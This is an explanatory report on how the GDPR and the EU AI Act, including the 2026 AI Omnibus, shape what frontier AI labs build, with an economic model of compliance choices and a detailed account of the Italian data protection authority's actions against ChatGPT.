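# How the GDPR and the EU AI Act change what frontier AI labs build

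## The two laws: duties, penalties and dates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) are European Union (EU) laws that bind companies developing AI, including those with headquarters and data centres outside Europe. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with information about people. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies in stages, and governs AI products and the models inside them. Both are EU regulations, which means they bind companies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. Lawyers, economists and AI companies disagree about whether the two laws change what the companies build, and whether any change stays inside Europe.

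Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Outsiders seldom see their budgets or internal plans, so they have to infer a lab's development priorities, the things it spends effort on, from six kinds of change. A lab may leave Europeans' posts out of its training data. It may add or remove a product feature, such as a switch that keeps a user's conversations out of training. It may run safety tests that it would otherwise have skipped. It may launch a product in the United States but hold it back in Europe. It may alter its corporate structure, for instance by opening an office in Dublin and moving decisions there. It may also shift its research towards some techniques and away from others, which is probably the hardest of these changes to observe.

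### The GDPR: data about people

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. A name, a location, an online username or a combination of details can identify someone. Public information counts, including a signed comment on a public forum or a newspaper's sentence about a named politician. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, retrieving, altering and using data. A lab that copies web pages, filters them and trains a model on them therefore processes personal data at every step, since any large sample of the web names many people. Regulators have disagreed about whether the finished model still contains personal data.

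The GDPR can apply wherever an organisation's servers are. An organisation with an establishment in the EU must comply for all processing connected with that establishment's activities. An organisation with no EU establishment must comply when it offers goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A lab that chooses to train a model on web text is the controller for that training. If the same lab runs its model for a hospital and handles the hospital's letters only on the hospital's instructions, the hospital is the controller and the lab is a processor, with lighter duties.

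A controller may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. For training a model, the practical choice is between consent and legitimate interest.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear action. The person may withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. A lab can meet these conditions with its own users because it can ask them, but it has no way of asking the millions of people whose names appear on scraped web pages.

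Legitimate interest allows a controller to process personal data without consent. The controller must show that the processing is necessary for an interest, which may be commercial and may be its own or someone else's. It must also show that the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest, taking particular care where those people are children. The controller makes this assessment itself before it starts processing, and a regulator may later disagree. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a lab has reason to collect arguments in its favour. The test can also lead to engineering work, because filtering out phone numbers, notifying users in advance and offering a simple objection form make the processing less intrusive and the balance easier to defend.

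The GDPR gives stronger protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things. It prohibits processing such data unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but not legitimate interest. Someone's public post about their own illness may therefore qualify, but a neighbour's post about it does not. A web-scale training set contains both kinds of post, and nobody can reliably separate them.

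The choice of legal basis also determines what control people have over their data. A lab that relies on consent must get a person's agreement before processing their data, while one that relies on legitimate interest may proceed until the person objects. People can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the lab must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override theirs. In a consumer product, consent means an opt-in and legitimate interest means an opt-out. Since most people leave default settings alone, an opt-out gives the lab far more data.

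The right to erasure entitles people to have their data deleted when they have withdrawn consent or successfully objected, or when the controller no longer needs the data or had no right to process it. Deleting an entry from a dataset is simple, but a trained model holds what it has learned across billions of parameters, with no entry for any one person, and retraining it from scratch is very expensive. A lab may instead block the model from producing output about that person, which hides the information without removing it from the model.

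Accuracy raises a similar difficulty. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct personal data that are inaccurate for the purposes at hand, and people can demand correction. Language models sometimes generate plausible but false statements about real people, and an engineer cannot correct a wrong birth date in a model by editing a database field. Labs that train general models also have trouble with two further principles, because they gather as much text as they can for uses that their customers have yet to invent. Purpose limitation restricts the use of data to purposes the controller specified when collecting them, and data minimisation restricts it to what those purposes require.

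Each member state has an independent data protection authority to enforce these rules. The *Guide to the GDPR* by the law firm Bird & Bird describes two ceilings on fines. The higher is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and covers breaches of the basic principles, including the rules on legal basis and consent. The lower is €10 million or 2%, and covers duties such as keeping records and assessing risks in advance. Turnover means that of the whole "undertaking", a competition law term that normally includes the parent group, so the ceiling for a breach in Google's AI work would take into account the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. The 4% exceeds €20 million once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion the ceiling is €4 billion, though authorities usually fine well below the maximum.

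An authority can also order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. This may hurt a chatbot provider more than a fine, because a chatbot cannot answer European users without processing their data. An order can therefore take the product off a national market within days, while a fine tends to follow an investigation lasting years.

A company that processes data across several member states has one lead authority for its cross-border cases, an arrangement lawyers call the "one-stop shop". The lead authority is that of the country where the company has its main establishment. This is its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices makes the decisions about data processing and has the power to carry them out. Authorities in other countries may object to the lead authority's draft decision, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection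 Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute. In urgent cases, any national authority may still impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority may proceed against it separately. A lab that sells to Europeans from San Francisco therefore has a reason to open a European office with real decision-making power, and it has some freedom to choose the country.

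### The AI Act: products and models

Like the EU's product-safety rules for toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act ties most of a company's duties to placing something on the EU market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act binds providers wherever they are based. A provider is whoever develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. The Act also covers providers and users outside the EU when people use an AI system's output inside it. It does not cover research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

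The research exemption has a limit. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the EU's executive body, a lab also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product. A model used purely for internal processes can fall outside this rule, but only if it does not affect people's rights and is not one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. It is therefore debatable how much freedom the research exemption leaves a lab that uses its strongest model only in-house.

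The AI Act separates AI systems from AI models. A model is a component that becomes a system when somebody adds parts such as a user interface. The network OpenAI trains is a model and ChatGPT is a system, so a frontier lab usually has duties for each. The European Commission describes four risk tiers for systems, based on what the system is for.

The Act bans the uses in its top tier. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of its staff, except for medical or safety reasons. The next tier is high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. This tier covers uses listed under eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. It also covers AI that is a safety component of a product already subject to safety law, such as a medical device, or that is itself such a product. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its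 risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

The transparency tier covers systems that might mislead people about what they are dealing with. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. All other systems, such as spam filters, are classed as minimal risk and carry no duties under the tiers. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group.

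The risk tiers depend on how a system is used, so a lab can influence which tier its product ends up in. Suppose a recruitment firm adapts a lab's chatbot to rank candidates. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the lab must give it documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The lab avoids this duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do that with a sentence in the terms of use, which costs much less than changing the model.

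The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from its risk tiers, because one model can perform many kinds of task and other companies build products on it. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission may also designate models on other grounds, including their autonomy and use of tools. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The model duties add to those of the risk tiers,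 so a lab with a systemic-risk model inside a chatbot must meet both the model duties and the chatbot's transparency duties. The GDPR continues to apply to any personal data involved.

The AI Act's fines for the worst breaches are higher than the GDPR's. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, lists a ceiling of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Misleading the authorities can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For large companies, the higher figure applies in each case. Model providers have a separate ceiling, also 3% or €15 million, which the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out. The Commission can fine a lab for intentional or negligent conduct, even just for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. When it sets the amount, it must take into account the lab's commitments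 under a code of practice, so signing one may help even a lab that later breaks the rules.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from model providers, evaluate their models itself, and then make requests under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks the 3% fine. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may open a structured dialogue. A lab with a systemic-risk model can then offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In principle, a safety measure could become a legal obligation for one lab without any finding that the lab had broken the law.

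### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by twelve months for regulated products. This amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for sensitive uses were due to start. The legislators' stated reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. Industry lobbying also played a part in the wider debate.

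| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; transparency duties, including marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
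| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026. Only older generative systems received extra time to add machine-readable marks, four months instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

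The AI Omnibus also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant for such content, or if the system's design makes such content a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. In the preamble, legislators list examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Little else in either law is this specific about engineering measures. The legislators add that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A lab may therefore train an image model that could produce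 this material, but may not release it in the EU without working protections.

The AI Office now also has exclusive authority over most AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, whose provider or a company in the same group developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same authority over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. If they suspect a breach by a system under the AI Office's control, they can ask it to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. AI Office officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal its records, and question its staff. If a company continues to defy the Office, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For most of a frontier lab's own products, one supervisor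 in Brussels replaces 27 national ones, so the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, gives a lab little reason to prefer one member state over another for its European office.

Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AI Omnibus extends that permission to providers of other AI systems and models. Because the GDPR protects this category of data most strictly, providers may use it only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. A frontier lab that wants to test whether its model treats ethnic groups differently now has a clearer legal route to the data it needs, but the law does not require it to run the test.

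The postponement of the high-risk duties limits what can be concluded from the evidence on the AI Act so far. None of these duties applies yet, so a company that has already redesigned a recruitment tool or a medical product either prepared early or acted for some other reason. Many products will be exempt even after the duties take effect. A type of system that is lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date stays exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Frontier labs replace their models every few months, so the exemption will probably benefit them less than companies whose products change more slowly.

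## Why a firm would change its product: the economic theory

A company that faces a new EU rule can change the product for all its users, make a separate version for the EU, delay the EU launch, stay out of the EU market, or carry on as before and risk a sanction. In economic theory, the company estimates what each response would cost and picks the cheapest. Real decisions are messier, because lawyers, engineers and sales staff want different things and nobody knows all the numbers. The theory is still useful because it shows which facts should change a company's decision, and so what to look for in the evidence.

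### The five responses as costs

A lab that changes its product everywhere pays to build the compliant version and loses some profit wherever customers like that version less. If it builds a separate EU version, it loses that profit only in the EU, but it must build, test and document every later update twice. A lab that delays its EU launch loses the profit it would have earned there in the meantime, and one that stays out loses that profit for as long as it is absent. A lab that keeps selling the product unchanged pays nothing at first, but its expected cost is p × (F + S), where p is the probability that a regulator acts, F is the fine, and S is the profit lost while an order to stop keeps the product off the market.

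Profit here means revenue minus the extra cost of serving the customers in question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, Financial Express reported. It could still have lost more by leaving Europe, because a lab's spending on research and training does not fall when it serves fewer customers.

This example uses invented round numbers. A lab has built an assistant that remembers what users told it in earlier conversations. The product would earn €1 billion in its first year, €200 million of it in the EU. The lab's lawyers are sure that EU law would allow a version that asks for consent before storing anything. This version costs €20 million to build, and because some users decline, it earns €10 million less in the EU and €30 million less elsewhere. Running both versions costs €50 million. If the lab spends six months talking to regulators,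 they will accept a few small changes that cost almost nothing, but the lab cannot tell in advance which ones. If it launches the original at once, there is a 30% chance that a regulator will fine it €150 million and take the product off the EU market for six months, which costs a further €100 million.

| Response | How the cost arises (€ million) | Cost | Cost if running two versions costs €20 million |
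|---|---|---|---|
| Change everywhere | 20 + 10 + 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Separate EU version | 20 + 10 + cost of running two versions | 80 | 50 |
| Delay six months | half of 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay out for the year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Carry on | 30% × (150 + 100) | 75 | 75 |

With the original numbers, the lab changes the product for everyone, and a user in Chicago sees a consent screen because of a European law. If the cost of running two versions falls from €50 million to €20 million, a separate EU version becomes cheapest and the user in Chicago sees nothing new, even though the law and the fine are the same. Changing one of the other original numbers can also change the result. If the chance of a sanction is 20% instead of 30%, carrying on costs €50 million and is cheapest. Delay is cheapest, at the same cost, if talks with regulators take three months instead of six. Staying out is harder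 to justify. It becomes cheapest when talks with regulators would fail and the EU market is small, for instance if EU profit were only €40 million a year.

The expected cost of carrying on without changing the product is the hardest to estimate. A company can estimate its engineering costs, but it has to guess the probability of a sanction from a few earlier cases. The size of the fine is also uncertain, and courts may annul it, as one did with the Italian data protection authority's fine on OpenAI. However, a company that ignores a regulator over one product will have to deal with the same officials over the next.

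### What the largest possible fine would cost a lab

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can now calculate in dollars the AI Act's 3% ceiling on fines for model providers. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the company's revenue as $4.59 billion for 2025, $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. Three per cent of those figures is about $138 million, about $489 million and almost $1 billion.

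The year matters because the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. In EU competition law, which uses a similar formula, this normally means the last full year before the decision, whenever the breach took place. If the Commission reads the AI Act in the same way, it could fine Anthropic at most $138 million in December 2026, but the limit for a decision in January 2027 would depend on revenue for the whole of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue is the same, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion, about eleven times as high for the same conduct. A later decision would therefore give the Commission more leverage over a company growing this fast.

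Even the higher figure is small beside what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $194 million a day. The $138 million ceiling equals about seventeen hours of these payments, and a $1.5 billion ceiling equals just under eight days.

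These commitments also affect how much a lab loses by leaving Europe. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reported that Anthropic has promised up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, about $110 billion to Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion to Google, and that it must make many of these payments however much capacity it uses. If a lab has idle capacity that it must pay for anyway, almost all the revenue from an additional European customer is profit, so staying out of Europe is expensive. If capacity is scarce, the lab can sell it to Americans instead, and staying out costs much less. A shortage of computing power could therefore explain a late European launch just as well as regulation.

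Anthropic's EU revenue is hard to estimate. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report based on a draft of the prospectus, put the United States at nearly two-thirds of 2025 sales. That leaves a little over $1.5 billion for all other countries. In November 2025 the company called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*, but that region includes Britain, Switzerland and the Gulf states. The EU's share of 2025 revenue was therefore below a third, and perhaps well below.

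To compare fines roughly with lost market access, suppose that a lab earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and that half of this is profit. A year off the EU market then costs it 10% of its annual revenue, so a fine at the 3% ceiling equals 3.6 months off the market. This holds for a lab of any size if its revenue is stable. The fine matters less for a growing lab, because the ceiling depends on last year's revenue while an order to leave the EU market removes this year's profit there. If revenue has grown tenfold in a year, the largest possible fine equals about eleven days off the market.

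Shareholders might care about the difference too. Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion. A 1% fall from that value would cost its owners $15 billion, ten times the projected ceiling for 2027. A long exclusion from the EU seems more likely than a fine to cause such a fall.

### When one version serves the whole world

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. Lawyers call it a *de facto* effect when companies apply EU rules elsewhere without being required to, and a *de jure* effect when other governments copy the rules.

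Bradford set five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU market must be so large that companies will not give it up. EU authorities must have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because a product that meets the strictest rule can usually be sold anywhere. They must also apply to something that cannot move away, such as European consumers, rather than something like an investment fund, which can leave Europe to escape a financial regulation. Production must be hard to divide, so that one version for the world is cheaper than several. This condition corresponds to the cost of running two versions in the invented example.

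*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. It separated a company's decision to stay in the EU from its decision to sell one version of its product or two, because Bradford's conditions influence them differently, though in practice a company may make both at once. Whether the company stays depends partly on the absolute size of the EU market and on European customers continuing to buy a product that has become more expensive or less capable. Whether it sells the compliant version worldwide depends partly on the EU market's size relative to the rest of the world, because a company with most of its customers elsewhere loses more by changing the product for them. Those customers also have to accept the changed product.

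Anthropic's sales are mostly American, so the relative size of the European market weakens its case for a global change. The cost of making two versions may still be a reason to make one. Siegmann and Anderljung describe "early forking", in which a developer has to change a fundamental feature early on and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. The earlier in development a rule applies, the more a second version costs. Frontier labs choose training data very early. If a European rule keeps certain data out of a model, the lab must either train a second model for everyone else or do without the data everywhere. A consent screen is added at the end, and the lab can show it only to some users.

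Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto effect mainly in high-risk products that multinational companies sell, such as medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some systems that sort people by biometric features. The Commission estimated that all high-risk systems together made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. They expected a smaller effect for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets tend to be regional, and little effect from the bans.

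They saw only a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread beyond Europe. Extending labels to other countries costs little, and customers may welcome them, but limiting them to Europe costs little too. Labels might still spread because removing them for non-Europeans could come to look dishonest. They were also cautious about the large models that other developers build on. They thought a global change possible if the models could not comply without fundamental changes and if the market for high-risk products grew a lot, since developers might then want anything built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

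Little of this can be tested yet. The high-risk duties have not started, and the proposal that Siegmann and Anderljung analysed contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, although they noted that amendments might add some. They published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Their method remains more useful than their list of products because it involves identifying the stage of development at which each requirement applies.

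The two forms of the Brussels effect can reinforce each other. A multinational company that already follows EU rules everywhere is at a disadvantage against local rivals that do not, so it has a reason to lobby other governments to adopt the same rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the AI Act, but that some states might borrow from it, notably California, which already had data protection laws similar to the GDPR.

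### Reasons for doubt

Software is a poor fit for the condition of indivisibility. A car maker that wants a different model for Europe may need another production line, whereas a lab can identify a user's country from a billing address or an internet connection and switch a feature off. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves doubted that two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, would have a strong de facto effect on large online platforms, because the platforms could limit the changes to Europe. This objection is convincing for filters, consent screens and launch dates. It is much weaker for what a model learns in training, and for safety tests, since the model a lab tests for the EU is the same one it offers everywhere else.

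Unclear rules may also lead a company to wait instead of redesigning its product. In the invented example, suppose the lab must choose between two designs without knowing which one the regulator will accept. A wrong guess would cost €20 million for rebuilding and €50 million in EU profit lost over three months. With even odds, the expected cost of guessing is €35 million. Waiting costs about €17 million a month, so waiting is cheaper than guessing if guidance will arrive within two months. If a wrong guess instead meant retraining the model for €500 million, with the same lost profit, the expected cost of guessing would be €275 million, and waiting would be cheaper for up to sixteen months. Vague rules about training data could therefore keep a product out of Europe for over a year without changing the product.

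Companies can also change which rules apply to them. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) borrow the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They distinguish between escaping the AI Act altogether, qualifying for an exemption such as the one for scientific research, and moving into a category with lighter duties. A firm might, for example, have a human sign off on a system's recommendations and then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI under the Act. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that fell outside the legal definition.

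Yew and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody has documented such conduct under the AI Act, so their list covers what firms would have reason to do, not what they are known to do. They trace the motive to compliance costs, citing figures of up to €400,000, or up to 17% of development costs. These sums may be enough of a motive for a small company. A frontier lab would hardly notice €400,000, and it has more to lose from restrictions on its data and features. The cheapest such move for a lab is probably to forbid high-risk uses in its terms of use.

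The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu also object that the AI Act's product-safety design limits its reach. Because the Act's duties apply to products sold in the EU, the maker of a recruitment tool owes nothing under the Act for identical software that it sells and runs only in Brazil. A government that copied the Act's procedures would not also get the GDPR and the EU's courts, which Europeans can rely on when a product that passed its checks still harms them. The objection has less force for general-purpose models, because a lab that sells one model worldwide cannot easily document or evaluate it for Europe alone.

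### Four predictions

The theory yields four predictions that the evidence can support or contradict.

1. Changes go global when a separate version costs more than a common one. Changes to training data and safety tests should then reach users everywhere, while consent screens, labels and blocked features should mostly stay in Europe. It would count against the prediction if labs often extended cheap interface changes to the whole world with no other law or customer demand pushing them to do so.

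2. Delays shrink as rules become clearer. After a regulator has explained what it will accept, the gap between the American and the European launch of similar products should narrow. If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of computing power, the work of translation and local support, or a rule that is clear but expensive.

3. Threats to market access move firms more than fines do. Companies should change their products within days or weeks of an order to stop, and respond slowly, or only in court, to a fine. Regulators often threaten both at once, so the most informative cases are those in which a company faced only one of them.

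4. Features that need the most personal data are hit first. An assistant that remembers its users or reads their email carries a higher risk of a sanction under the GDPR than one that solves equations. If labs held back mathematical or coding tools in Europe for as long as personalised ones, data protection law would be a poor explanation for either delay.

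## ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek before the Italian data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued emergency orders to the makers of three chatbots to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The first order, in February 2023, concerned Replika, a companion app made by the San Francisco company Luka. Orders followed for ChatGPT in March 2023 and for DeepSeek, a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, in January 2025. OpenAI and Luka both changed their products, and the Garante fined both companies. ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month, while DeepSeek stayed blocked. These cases allow a test of the prediction that threats to market access change firms' behavior more than fines do.

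### From a software bug to a stop order

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. Some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards may also have been visible to other users. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision on the case, reports that the exposure lasted nine hours and affected 1.2% of the paying users active during that time, including 440 people in Italy. OpenAI blamed a bug in an open-source library and fixed it the same day. It told the Irish data protection authority within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows, but it did not tell the Italian one.

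After the leak drew the Garante's attention, its president ordered OpenAI on 30 March to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Most of the Garante's objections did not concern the leak. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although its terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users.

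The two sides met by video on 5 April, and OpenAI asked the authority to lift the order. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended:

1. publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trains on their data;
2. give non-users a tool for objecting to that training;
3. give people a tool for correcting false statements about them, or for erasing the data if correction is technically impossible;
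4. show the privacy notice before people register;
5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest;
6. give users a tool for objecting, if it chose legitimate interest;
7. ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante. It also had to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

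None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model or remove anything from its existing training data. The most consequential condition was probably the one on legal basis, where the Garante let OpenAI choose. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, so it could keep using Italian users' conversations until they objected. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the stop order.

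### What OpenAI changed, and for whom

The Garante required tools for objecting to data processing and correcting personal data "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI had to decide how much more widely to offer them. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands*, reproduces the authority's list of the changes, which shows how widely most of them apply.

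| Change | Where OpenAI offered it | Condition for returning to Italy? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on how it trains models with personal data | Worldwide | Yes |
| Privacy policy linked from the sign-up page | No regional limit listed | Yes |
| Form for non-users to object to training | Europe | Yes |
| Form for users to object to training | Europe | Yes |
| Requests to erase false statements | Europe | Yes |
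| Button for existing users to confirm their age | Italy | Yes |
| Date of birth at sign-up | No regional limit listed | Yes |
| Age verification by an outside company | Italy | No, due by September 2023 |
| Switch to turn off chat history and training | Worldwide | Not requested in that form |

Not all of these measures were new. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to refuse training since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, at first by writing to customer support and from February 2023 through an online form. It confirmed at a hearing that it had introduced the objection form for non-users only after the Garante intervened. It is hard to tell from outside how well the forms worked. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) tested the link and found that it opened, but noted that this did not show whether anything happened inside the system afterwards.

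The chat-history switch is the most visible change and the hardest to attribute. TechPlugged reported that OpenAI introduced it in the week ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI offered it to all users and did not train on conversations held with history turned off. In the first version, the switch controlled both history and training, so users who refused training there also gave up saved conversations. The Garante had asked for an easy way to object only for people in Italy, and the form already provided one. The timing suggests that the Italian case hastened the switch. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to offer it, because companies worried that their employees would paste confidential material into ChatGPT.

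Of OpenAI's changes, the age checks followed the order most literally. In April 2023 the company only asked people their age, blocking new users who said they were under 13 and requiring those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. For the verification due in September it hired Yoti, a British age-verification company. Users could take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a temporary charge of £0.30 on a credit card. Yoti passed only a session number and the result to OpenAI. OpenAI's risk assessment for the system covered only users in Italy. In its defence, the company argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification and that it had complied voluntarily.

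This only partly fits the prediction that interface changes stay local when they are easy to make. The age check, which would put off some new users, applied only in Italy. The objection forms covered Europe, where the same law applies and other authorities could have made the same demands. The training notice and the chat-history switch went to everyone, including people no regulator had mentioned. A web page explaining how a company trains its models costs almost nothing to show worldwide, and hiding it from Americans would have looked odd.

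The stop order had less effect on the model itself. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needs it to learn how language works. It described filters that removed sites consisting mainly of personal information, and noted that website owners can block its web crawler, GPTBot. Only the option to block GPTBot gave outsiders a new say over what went into future models, and the Garante had not ordered it.

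### A fine that did not last

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December. The fine was 1.58% of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover of about €948 million. The GDPR's 4% ceiling would have allowed about €38 million for the most serious infringement.

The €15 million fine has three parts. OpenAI owed €9 million for not settling on a legal basis before it started processing personal data, for telling people too little and for not checking ages. It owed €320,000 for not reporting the data leak to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million was for running an information campaign without first agreeing the content with the Garante. That campaign consisted of a newspaper interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer and space bought in two dailies. The Garante also ordered a new six-month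 campaign, the first time it had used this power (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

OpenAI's main defence was that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a mass product. It argued that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered the service and started using it. The Garante rejected this because anyone in Europe could use ChatGPT from the first day, and a company has to comply before it processes personal data, however popular the product later becomes. The Garante found the negligence serious, but counted the 2023 product changes in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

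OpenAI appealed. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge accepted OpenAI's ground of appeal on jurisdiction and did not examine the other nine, so she did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

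The dispute was about timing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante had opened formal proceedings twenty days earlier but did not decide the case until November.

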